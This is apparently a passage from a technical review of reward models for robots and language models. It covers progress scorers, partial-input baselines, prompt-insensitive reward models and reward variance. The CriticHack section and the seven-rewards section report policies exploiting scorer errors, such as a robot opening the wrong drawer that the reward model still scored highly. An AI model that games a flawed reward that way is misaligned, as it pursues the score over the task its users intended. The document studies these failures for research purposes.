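Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) show in *Robometer* that such a model can predict progress well without telling good behaviour from bad. They fine-tuned a general vision-language model on recordings of robot successes and failures. In successful runs, its progress estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with elapsed time, but its final scores for successes and failures of the same task differed by only 0.008 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own model, also called Robometer, learns both from progress and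 from comparisons between runs, including failed ones. In tests on unfamiliar scenes, training on progress alone gave a correlation of 0.93 with time and a gap of 0.08 between success and failure scores. Adding comparisons and failed runs widened the gap to 0.32 and left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.94.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that any score that rises with time passes the correlation test. They tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked whole runs well enough to select among them, but the step-by-step scores tracked how far along the run was more closely than they tracked the actual state of the task.

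Reward models show a similar weakness when compared with human judgments of real robot runs. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models with people's rankings of different policies that attempted the same task from similar starting conditions, which is close to ranking whole runs in the same context. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on pick-and-place tasks, but only 52% to 62% on tool-use tasks. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl that the instruction had told it to avoid, and all three models still gave the run high scores. Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of failed runs in the training data. This fits the Robometer result, although tool use is also harder to judge from video.

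In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's estimated probability of success as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own completion signal raised the success rate by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, an increase within the margin of error. On a physical robot, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the completion signal.

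Robometer had looked accurate beforehand, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failures were limited to runs that opened the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time. Even when the instruction was changed to name the upper drawer, runs that opened the middle drawer still scored higher. Robometer's scores reflected whether a drawer opened but not whether it was the one named in the instruction.

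Luo and colleagues explain why both outcomes became more common. With the usual penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the best policy gives each run τ a probability proportional to

π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β),

where π₀ is the initial policy, r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is large, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average score exceeds the average over all the initial policy's runs. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the overall average was only 0.32 because most attempts achieved little. Both therefore grew at the expense of the other failures.

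For a block-stacking task, where stacking the wrong cube competes directly with stacking the right one, they compared those two averages before any training and predicted that wrong-cube stacks would increase in one of three arrangements. The rate fell to zero in the other two arrangements and rose from 20% to 69% in the predicted one. The error also disappeared in the predicted arrangement when, after each run, they returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position in the simulator and rendered the video for Robometer again, so that moving the wrong cube no longer earned any reward.

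## Models that reach a verdict from half of their input

Robometer received both a video and an instruction, but its scores depended mostly on the video. Years earlier, researchers had found a similar pattern in text classifiers by withholding part of the input, and then disagreed about what that test proves. Others have since applied the same kind of test to the reward models that score chatbots' answers.

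In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under different conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance once position no longer predicted the shape. It had learned to classify the pictures by position instead of shape. As with the brake light, testing on held-out examples from the same source couldn't reveal this.

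One of their real examples comes close to a scorer that ignores the action. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and to predict from that hospital's pneumonia rate. The rate works like b(x), the part of a score that depends only on the context. It is right on average for that hospital's patients, but can't distinguish the sick ones from the healthy ones.

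### Judging a sentence without its premise

The best-known tests of this kind concern *natural language inference*. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The answer should depend on both sentences.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using single words and pairs of adjacent words. On SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, it chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which draws on more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

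The clues came from how crowd workers wrote the data. They saw a photo caption and had to invent one hypothesis for each label. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock, the entailed sentence mentions "at least three people", the neutral one adds a purpose (she wants to provide for her family), and the contradiction contains "not". Across the dataset, "nobody" and "sleeping" suggest contradiction, and long hypotheses tend to be neutral.

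A *partial-input baseline* is a model trained on only part of the input, to test how well that part alone predicts the label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a model that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets. It reached 69.0% on SNLI. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets but not on the other four, so the problem varies a great deal with the data. On one dataset it beat the best published system that read both sentences, 86.6% to 80.6%. According to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), hypothesis-only classifiers also score well when language models write the pairs instead of crowd workers, and the clues in one language model's data carry over better to another's than to SNLI.

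Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models that receive both sentences use these clues too. They divided the test examples into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. But the hard examples may also be harder for a model that reads both sentences properly, so we can't tell from the gap alone how the models reach their answers.

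### The dispute over what the baselines prove

Data can contain shortcuts even when a baseline that sees only half of the input fails. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrated this by adding a code word to every premise and another to every hypothesis. The word A in the premise with B in the hypothesis meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. The other combinations followed the same scheme, so each code word appeared equally often with all three labels. A model therefore needs both sentences to use the code, but it can then score 100% without understanding either.

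They also found a natural case in which a model uses both parts of its input but still relies on a shortcut. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1% on SNLI. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the added noun was "camera", and the model switched correctly to contradiction. In the training data, children in captions that mention a camera tend to be smiling at it.

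Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that the opposite inference is also unsafe. They selected examples that a hypothesis-only model or a word-counting model had classified correctly, which are the most likely to contain clues. Then they rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a lush field but follows from one that puts her on an ox in the Sahara.

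A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary full pairs gave the new correct answer in 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples. A model that read only the hypothesis would have repeated its old answer each time. The RoBERTa model was right on 90% of the pairs that changed from contradiction to entailment, but only 42% of those that changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" because a successful one shows only that a full-input model might be ignoring the context.

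Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of check in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They replaced the premise with one from an unrelated example, which made neutral the right answer, and counted how often a model changed its earlier answer of entailment or contradiction. Models trained on MultiNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. On RTE, a two-label inference dataset, the figure was 97% to 100%. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, models changed their answers about 98% of the time even though a partial-input baseline did very well on the same data, so the baseline's strength was a poor guide to how full-input models behaved.

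Both sides were partly right, because some models rely on the clues and others don't. The only way to find out whether a given model does is to test it. The fault could be corrected in at least one model. Adding mismatched pairs labelled neutral to its training data raised its rate of changed answers from 71.5% to 99.7% and left its ordinary test accuracy at 89.3%.

Elazar and colleagues also warn against the simplest version of the test, which deletes part of the input to a model trained on complete inputs. The partial input is unlike the training data, so the model's behaviour may reflect that unfamiliarity rather than how it treats complete inputs. Swapping also has a weakness, because a model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would pass.

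Benchmarks in which a judge must find the step where an agent's attempt went wrong have similar problems. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replaying the runs could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Where such steps are rare, the labelled step is nearly always where the agent gave up, so a rule that picks the last step is almost always right. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) therefore tests judges by moving one cue in a run while leaving the error in place, so that any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

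### Mathematics reward models without the question

For a language reward model, the prompt corresponds to the premise and the response to the hypothesis. The response is the action, so a reward model that scores a response without using the prompt is context-insensitive, which is the opposite failure from ignoring the action. It may still separate good responses from bad ones sharply, as long as the difference is visible in the text of the responses.

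Xu and colleagues found that deleting the question from a mathematics problem barely affected which solution won. This result looks like evidence of the fault. They tested two reward models from the Skywork family, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two derived from Llama 3.1, with 8 billion each. One of the Llama models is an *outcome* reward model, which scores a finished solution. The other three are *process* reward models, which score every step, and the researchers used the score of the last step.

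Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each question and measured how much each solution's score changed when they altered the input. Replacing the question's numbers with random ones could change the scores more than swapping in another problem's question, most clearly on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Cutting the solution down to its final answer changed the scores more than any other deletion. They show these changes as distributions without averages, so the accuracy of the selected solutions is a clearer measure. The table lists this accuracy as a percentage, averaged over four problem sets.

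| What the reward model saw | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | Llama outcome model, best of 8 | Llama process model, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps removed | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of the steps removed | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
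| Another problem's question | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

The Llama columns are more informative, because the solver in the Skywork column was already so accurate that selection could add only about two points. The Llama outcome model raised accuracy by 10.4 points when it was given the question and by 7.4 points when it wasn't, so the solution alone accounted for about 70% of the benefit. The benefit disappeared when the model was given the wrong question.

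A scorer that ignored the question would have picked the same solutions in all three cases, so these reward models do use the question when they have one. The deletion test alone would have been misleading in the way Elazar and colleagues describe. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models check whether the text is consistent, not whether the reasoning solves the problem. The figures fit that conclusion, because a wrong question makes the text inconsistent and a missing one doesn't. They would also fit a model that can reconstruct the question from the solution and checks the steps.

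These models do not ignore the action either, since removing half of the solution made their choices worse. However, this is a weak test of whether a model is sensitive to the action. Missing steps are easy to notice, and a model can react to them without being able to tell which of two complete solutions contains the mistake.

### Chat reward models with most of the conversation missing

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people compared two chatbot responses to the same conversation. They then hid a growing share of the conversation, starting from the beginning, and measured how often the model still scored the preferred response higher.

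The model was right 72.0% of the time when it saw the whole conversation. Its accuracy was 71.9% with half of the conversation hidden and 68.5% with 90% hidden. Guessing would give 50%, so the model kept 84% of its advantage over chance with a tenth of the conversation. Dou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to judge mostly from the response.

The order of the deletions weakens that conclusion. A conversation usually ends with the request that the response must answer, and Dou and colleagues found that the relevant parts of the context tend to come late. When they hid 97% of the context, accuracy fell to 61.8%. Hiding that additional 7% lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, almost twice the drop from hiding the first 90%, which suggests that the model did read the final request. But 61.8% is still well above chance, so a good part of what people preferred was visible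 in the response with hardly any context.

Dou and colleagues also measured *attention*, the weight that a language model gives to each part of its input as it computes its output. They report that the context received little attention, but the response also received little, and most of the weight went to special markers at the boundaries of the text. Depending on the layer, the context received between 5% and 22% of the weight in total and the response between 6% and 20%, so these numbers don't show that the model favors the response over the context.

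Their hand-made examples are more direct. They edited the conversation so that a good response no longer suited it, and the reward model still gave the response a high score. In one example, the score rose slightly, from 2.87 to 2.95. A few chosen cases can't show how common this is, but the test makes the right comparison because the response stays the same while its quality falls.

Their remedy, AttnRM, uses a language model to mark the parts of the conversation that matter for judging the response. Training rewards attention to those parts and penalises attention that concentrates on a few words. In comparisons on helpfulness, chatbots trained with the resulting scores won 38% and lost 22% against chatbots trained with a standard reward model. For summaries of online posts, they won 62% and lost 29%.

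### Similar prompts that need different answers

A more demanding test keeps both the prompt and the response intact and checks whether the model can tell if they belong together. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a benchmark, Contrast Instructions. Each item has two prompts that look alike but need different answers, such as what RAM stands for in computing and what ROM stands for. The items come from four datasets, covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. Shen and colleagues chose prompts whose numerical representations were similar, but not so similar that the prompts were likely to mean the same thing.

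They computed two measures. *Response consistency* is how often the reward model, given one of the prompts, scores that prompt's answer above the other prompt's answer. *Instruction consistency* is how often it scores an answer higher with that answer's own prompt than with the other prompt.

| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Reward models based on LLaMA 7B | 53.6 | 49.4 |
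| People | 82.8 | 81.7 |

The human figures come from the majority vote of three of the researchers on 100 items. By comparison, reward models trained in the standard way performed close to chance.

Shen and colleagues' benchmark uses the same two answers for two prompts, with a different answer better for each prompt. A scorer of the form g(a), which ignores the prompt, ranks the answers in the same order both times. It is therefore right for one prompt and wrong for the other, and its response consistency is 50% if both prompts count. A scorer of the form b(x), which ignores the answer, gives both answers the same score and can only guess. A scorer of the form b(x) + g(a) responds to both prompt and answer but still gets 50%, because b(x) adds the same amount to both answers' scores and leaves their order unchanged. A result near 50% is therefore consistent with all three faults. Ordinary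 preference pairs can help distinguish them, because a scorer that ignores the answer still has to guess, while one that ignores the prompt can do well by preferring better-written text.

Another, more ordinary explanation is that these models were small by current standards and were trained on few answers that addressed a different question, since preference data rarely contain them.

Response consistency matters more than instruction consistency for choosing an action because, like same-context ranking, it compares two actions in one context. Instruction consistency compares one action in two contexts, so it also depends on b(x), which pairwise training doesn't determine. Shen and colleagues expected the lower result on instruction consistency for a related reason, which is that the models had been trained to rank responses, not prompts.

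Two repairs together helped a little, raising response consistency to 57.3% and instruction consistency to 54.1%. One replaced words in the training responses with synonyms, and the other averaged each score with the scores of similar training examples. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model on examples in the benchmark's format and used it to train a chatbot. On 500 questions from the Stack Exchange sites, human evaluators judged its answers more useful than those of a chatbot trained with the standard reward model.

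Newer reward models do better on a related test. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) collected four responses, written in deliberately different styles, to each of 1,097 requests. For each response, a language model then wrote a prompt that made that response the most suitable of the four. For a request to define armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

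Every response is the right answer to one of the prompts, so a scorer that ignores the prompt orders exactly 50% of the pairs correctly and picks the right response from all four exactly 25% of the time, apart from ties. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the strongest of the 24 models that Zhou and Li tested, scored 70.0% on the pairs and 49.2% on picking from all four, so it clearly uses the prompt. The weaker Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO scored 55.4% and 31.1%, not far above a scorer that ignores the prompt. Some of the errors may be in the labels, since language models wrote and filtered the items and people inspected a fifth of them.

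### Separating the prompt-free part of a reward

Mao and colleagues tried to measure how much of a reward model's preference comes from the responses alone. They first tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that performed well on common benchmarks. They took pairs of responses from its training data, replaced the prompt with other prompts from the same data, and recomputed the gap between the two scores. The gaps stayed centred on their original values. Neither response is likely to fit a random prompt, so most of the original gap can't have come from how well the responses suited their prompt.

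To separate the two sources, they write the reward as

r(x,a) = r₁(x,a) + r₂(a),

where r₂ is the *prompt-free* reward, which depends only on the response, and r₁ is the *prompt-related* reward. Preferences depend on differences, so they split the gap between two responses a and a′ in the same way: Δr(x) = Δr₁(x) + Δr₂. The prompt-free gap Δr₂ has no x in it, because it must be the same for every prompt.

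Many splits would satisfy that equation. Mao and colleagues choose the one in which the prompt-related part, averaged over prompts, favours neither response:

average over x of σ(Δr(x) − Δr₂) = ½,

where σ is the function that turns a gap in scores into a probability of preference. The left side falls steadily as Δr₂ rises, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval. The average runs over prompts that could plausibly have led to both responses. In practice, they draw prompts at random and give more weight to those under which the two responses are more probable.

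Suppose a reward model prefers a to a′ by 10 points under one prompt and prefers a′ to a by 1 point under each of two others, and all three prompts are equally plausible. The plain average gap is 2.67, which would suggest a strong general preference for a. The equation gives a prompt-free gap of about 0.1, because σ limits how much a single extreme prompt can affect the result. This fits the example better, since the model prefers a′ under two of the three prompts.

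During training, the method sorts each batch by prompt-free gap. It updates the reward model only on pairs where the gap is small or negative, and puts the rest back for later. A large positive gap means that the model already prefers the chosen response whatever the prompt. Ordinary training would update on these pairs too, which would mainly strengthen that preference.

To check that the method finds what it should, Mao and colleagues built a dataset in which the preferred response was the longer one in 80% of pairs. Under ordinary training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly for those pairs and fell for the others, as expected of a model learning to reward length. Their method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 50.6% to 55.8%.

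In a second dataset, they copied half of the examples, added to each copy a request for the longest or shortest possible response, and reversed the preference to match. Ordinary training on the mixture scored 46.4%, and their method scored 51.6%, about the same as training without the added pairs (52.0%). The method thus prevented the drop in score, but training on prompts that reverse a preference did not improve the model on this benchmark.

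With 300,000 ordinary preference pairs as training data, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 72% to 82% for a model based on Llama 3 8B, and from 66% to 75% for one based on Mistral 7B. An earlier method with the same aim reached 77% and 70%. When the reward model picked the best of 32 responses, its picks' length-corrected win rate against a reference chatbot rose from 35.8% to 44.7%. These benchmarks measure overall quality, so they don't establish how much of the gain came from greater use of the prompt.

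Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a real reward model may not be a simple sum of a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part, so they use the prompt-free part to choose training examples and don't use the prompt-related part as a score. Some prompt-free preferences are also justified. For example, garbled text is a bad response to almost any prompt, and a reward model should penalize it whatever the prompt.

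Both parts of the split belong to d(x,a), since b(x) cancels when two responses share a prompt. A reward model with a large prompt-free gap therefore gives responses clearly different scores. The two faults cause similar errors only where the right order depends on the prompt. For example, a model that always prefers the longer response ranks responses in the wrong order when the user asks for a short one, and its choice is then as bad as that of a scorer whose action part is reversed. A scorer that hardly reacts to the response has small gaps of both kinds, so a small prompt-free gap doesn't show that a reward model works well.

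## Reward models that barely separate responses to the same prompt

Accuracy on preference pairs measures only whether the better response gets the higher score. A reward model that gives the better response 0.501 and the worse one 0.500 counts as correct, just like one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1. But *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that training a policy on the scores slows down as the gaps between them shrink, however accurate the reward model is.

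### Reward variance

They measure the gaps with *reward variance*, which is how widely a reward model's scores spread over one policy's responses to one prompt. For a policy π, a prompt x and a reward model r, it is

Var(x) = average over a of (r(x,a) − r̄(x))²,

where the responses a come from π and r̄(x) is their average score. An equivalent form is

Var(x) = ½ × average over a and a′ of (r(x,a) − r(x,a′))²,

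where a and a′ are two independent responses from π. The second form contains only differences between responses to the same prompt, so b(x), the part of the score that the context fixes, cancels. If b(x) is the policy's average score, reward variance is the average of d(x,a)², the squared action part.

The household agent with the dirty plate went to the sink 60% of the time, where its chance of success was 0.9, and to the cabinet 40% of the time, where its chance was 0.1. If a scorer returned those chances, its reward variance would be 0.6 × 0.32² + 0.4 × 0.48² = 0.154. The second form gives the same number, because two independent choices differ 48% of the time, the squared difference between their scores is then 0.64, and half of 0.48 × 0.64 is 0.154. A scorer that returned 0.59 for the sink and 0.57 for the cabinet would rank the two actions in the same order, but its reward variance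 would be about 0.0001.

Responses of equal quality should get equal scores, so low reward variance is not always a flaw in the scorer. For example, when an automatic checker returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy is right with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p). This is close to zero for any prompt that the policy almost always or almost never gets right. Reward variance therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy. It also does not measure whether the scores rank responses correctly.

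### Why small gaps slow training

Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train a language model on a reward, shift probability towards responses that score above average. For one prompt, the gradient of the expected reward is

average over a of (r(x,a) − r̄(x)) · ∇ log π(a | x),

where ∇ log π(a | x) is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make response a more likely. The first factor is d(x,a). If all the responses that the policy is likely to write score close to the average, every term that matters is close to zero, even if the average itself is poor.

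*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou et al., 2023) shows that the length of the gradient for a prompt x is at most 6 · L · J · Var(x)^(1/3), where L is the maximum length of a response in tokens, J measures how strongly the network's outputs react to its parameters, and Var(x) is the variance of the reward across responses to x. Adam, the standard optimiser, does not solve the problem of small gradients, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch and a prompt with low reward variance still contributes little compared with the others. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, has the same weakness.

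They found the problem in practice with two older language models, GPT-2 and T5, on the GRUE benchmark. In three of its seven datasets, many inputs had a poor average reward that barely varied between responses, and reinforcement learning did little for them. Higher learning rates and more random sampling did not help enough. A short phase of supervised training on good responses, which changed the policy but not the reward function, worked better. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

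A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that low reward variance makes the higher derivatives small too. Their first theorem concerns the standard set-up, with its penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Let t be the training time until the expected reward for some prompt has risen by a chosen amount. Then

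t ≥ C · (average of Var(x) over the training prompts)^(−1/3),

where the initial policy determines Var(x), and C depends on the chosen amount, the strength of the penalty, L and J. The reward that has to rise can be the reward model's score or the true reward. Between the two household scorers, the reward variance falls by a factor of 1,600, which raises the minimum time about twelvefold.

The theorem shows how the minimum time scales, but it can't be used to predict how long a run will take. The constant C includes a factor of 1/(8L²J²), and with responses of up to 512 tokens, 8L² alone is over two million. J can also grow during training, which would weaken the bound. A minimum time also doesn't guarantee that high variance leads to fast training. *MMR1* (2025) shows that for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, without the penalty, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least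 proportional to its reward variance. But this improvement is in the training reward, which may differ from the true reward.

### Accurate but slow, inaccurate but fast

The second theorem of Razin and colleagues compares two artificial reward models. One ranks every response correctly, so its accuracy is perfect, but its scores all lie between 0 and 1/T. Its reward variance is therefore at most 1/T², and the time needed to raise the true reward grows at least in proportion to T. Because T can be as large as we choose, training can be arbitrarily slow.

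The other reward model gives a score of 1 to a single good response and scores near zero, in the wrong order, to everything else. If there are 1,000 possible responses, it ranks at most 0.2% of the pairs correctly. Yet training with it takes time at most proportional to 1/π(a\*), where π(a\*) is the initial probability of that good response. This is fast only by comparison, because any exact long text has a tiny probability. A more general version of the theorem allows either reward model to have almost any accuracy, so the result means that accuracy doesn't determine the speed, not that accuracy is harmful.

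For best-of-N, by contrast, Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because the choice depends only on the order of the scores. In practice, the gaps between scores must still be larger than the rounding, and for the GPT-5 grader they often were not.

Two good responses, a₁ and a₂, illustrate the third theorem. One reward model gives 1 to a₁ and −1 to everything else, and another does the same for a₂. A policy that often writes a₁ and almost never a₂ gets varied scores from the first reward model but almost always −1 from the second, so it learns quickly from the first and arbitrarily slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes a₂ and almost never a₁, even if both policies start with the same average true reward. A reward model can therefore be action-insensitive on one policy's responses but not on another's.

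The proofs simplify real training. The first theorem covers ordinary language models, but the second and third assume a *tabular* policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every response to every prompt, so training on one prompt has no effect on any other. All three assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses.

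### Seven rewards for one language model

To test the theory under ordinary conditions, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on seven different rewards. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human judgment. They also used it to label the preference pairs for five new reward models. These five differ in how many of their training prompts had pairs of the policy's own responses. The other prompts had responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

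The sixth reward was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which keeps the order of the responses to each prompt but nearly removes the gaps between their scores. The seventh was unmodified ArmoRM. The policy trained on about 8,300 prompts with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares sampled responses to the same prompt, in this case two at a time.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
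|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, half of the prompts shrunk | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the shrunken reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, each covering half of the prompts, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training on a learned reward model, however, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, as the policy exploited the model's errors. Training on accurate rewards also changed the policy less for a given level of true reward.

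After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Accuracy, averaged over both kinds of responses, had a correlation of −0.40 with the rise in the true reward. These figures come from only a handful of rewards, and the researchers designed one of them to be both perfectly accurate and low in variance, which lowers the correlation for accuracy. The average of accuracy and reward variance best predicted the rise in the true reward, with a correlation of 0.94.

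Three variations used a policy with 1 billion parameters, one of them with different initial training and another with a different true reward. Reward variance still correlated fairly well with the rise in the training reward (0.66 to 0.94), but less well with the rise in the true reward (0.26 to 0.41). One would expect this, because reward variance doesn't depend on whether the scores are in the right order.

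### The scale of the scores

Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the reward variance by 100 without making the reward model any better at telling responses apart. To compare rewards fairly, Razin and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 500 prompts and divided each reward's scores by their standard deviation over all 5,000 responses.

After this step the scores have a total variance of 1, so the average reward variance is roughly the share that lies within prompts. The table therefore also shows how much of each reward was b(x). About three quarters of the true reward's variance lay between prompts, compared with 37% for the reward model trained only on the policy's own responses. When b(x) is large, dividing by the overall spread shrinks the gaps between responses to the same prompt, even though b(x) has no effect on the gradient. This choice of scale may explain part of the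 learned reward models' early lead over the true reward.

As a check with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the researchers instead divided each reward by the square root of its average reward variance, which gives all rewards the same average gap size. The original measure of reward variance still correlated at 0.94 with the rise in the training reward, but its correlation with the rise in the true reward fell from 0.41 to 0.28. Multiplying the shrunken reward by a single factor cannot restore it, because its gaps are missing on particular prompts.

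Simply scaling up the scores did not change the trends in preliminary tests either. When the true gradient is small, noise from the few sampled responses can dominate the estimate, and a larger scale amplifies that noise too. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports a related problem in image generators, where common reward models give nearly equal scores to images made from the same prompt, and normalising the scores within that group magnifies tiny differences.

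Combining several judgments into one score can also reduce the variance. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model graded 16 responses to each prompt against a rubric. Merging the criteria into a single number gave a reward variance of 0.10, lower than for any separate group of criteria.

### One reward model for different policies

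For the third theorem, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and six policies with about 1 to 3 billion. The table gives the rise in the true reward after two epochs, averaged over three runs. The researchers did the supervised training of the "Tuned" policies themselves, while the "Instruct" policies are Meta's versions trained to follow instructions. The numbers in the header are RewardBench scores, where higher is better.

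| Policy | GRM-Llama 3B (90.9) | GRM-Gemma 2B (88.4) | Tulu 8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma 2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, tuned | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 1B, tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 1B, Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia 2.8B, tuned | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3B, tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3B, Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

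The Tulu reward model was the best of the four for the tuned Llama 1B and the worst for the Instruct version of the same size. This supports the theorem. The three larger policies support it less, because for each one the reward model with the highest RewardBench score also raised the true reward most, although the four results for Llama 3B Instruct are too close to tell apart.

The reward variance also depended on which policy generated the responses. GRM-Gemma's reward variance was 0.500 for responses from the tuned Llama 1B and 0.261 for responses from the Instruct version.

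High reward variance does not ensure a large rise in the true reward. RM-Gemma had the highest reward variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most in training. But it ranked only 64% to 68% of the policies' responses correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for the other reward models, and it produced the smallest rise in the true reward for four of the six policies.

### Predicting the score before the response exists

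If the prompt determines much of a score, part of the score should be predictable without seeing a response. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* with 4,000 prompts, five language models and three reward models. They sampled 32 responses from each language model to each prompt and averaged the scores. They then used a separate embedding model to turn each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers, and fitted a linear formula to predict the average score from that list. The table shows the share of the variation in average scores that the formula explained on the half of the prompts kept out of training. Each range covers the five language models.

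| Reward model | All prompts | Coding | Mathematics | Following instructions | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

A negative value means that the formula did worse than always guessing the average. Some of its success on all prompts came from recognising the type of task, since its predictions within mathematics were often nearly useless for two of the reward models. Even so, the success of such a simple formula is surprising, because all three reward models were trained on pairwise comparisons, which do not fix the level of a prompt's scores. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that reward models end up with one common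 scale because their training data contain many prompts with only a few responses each.

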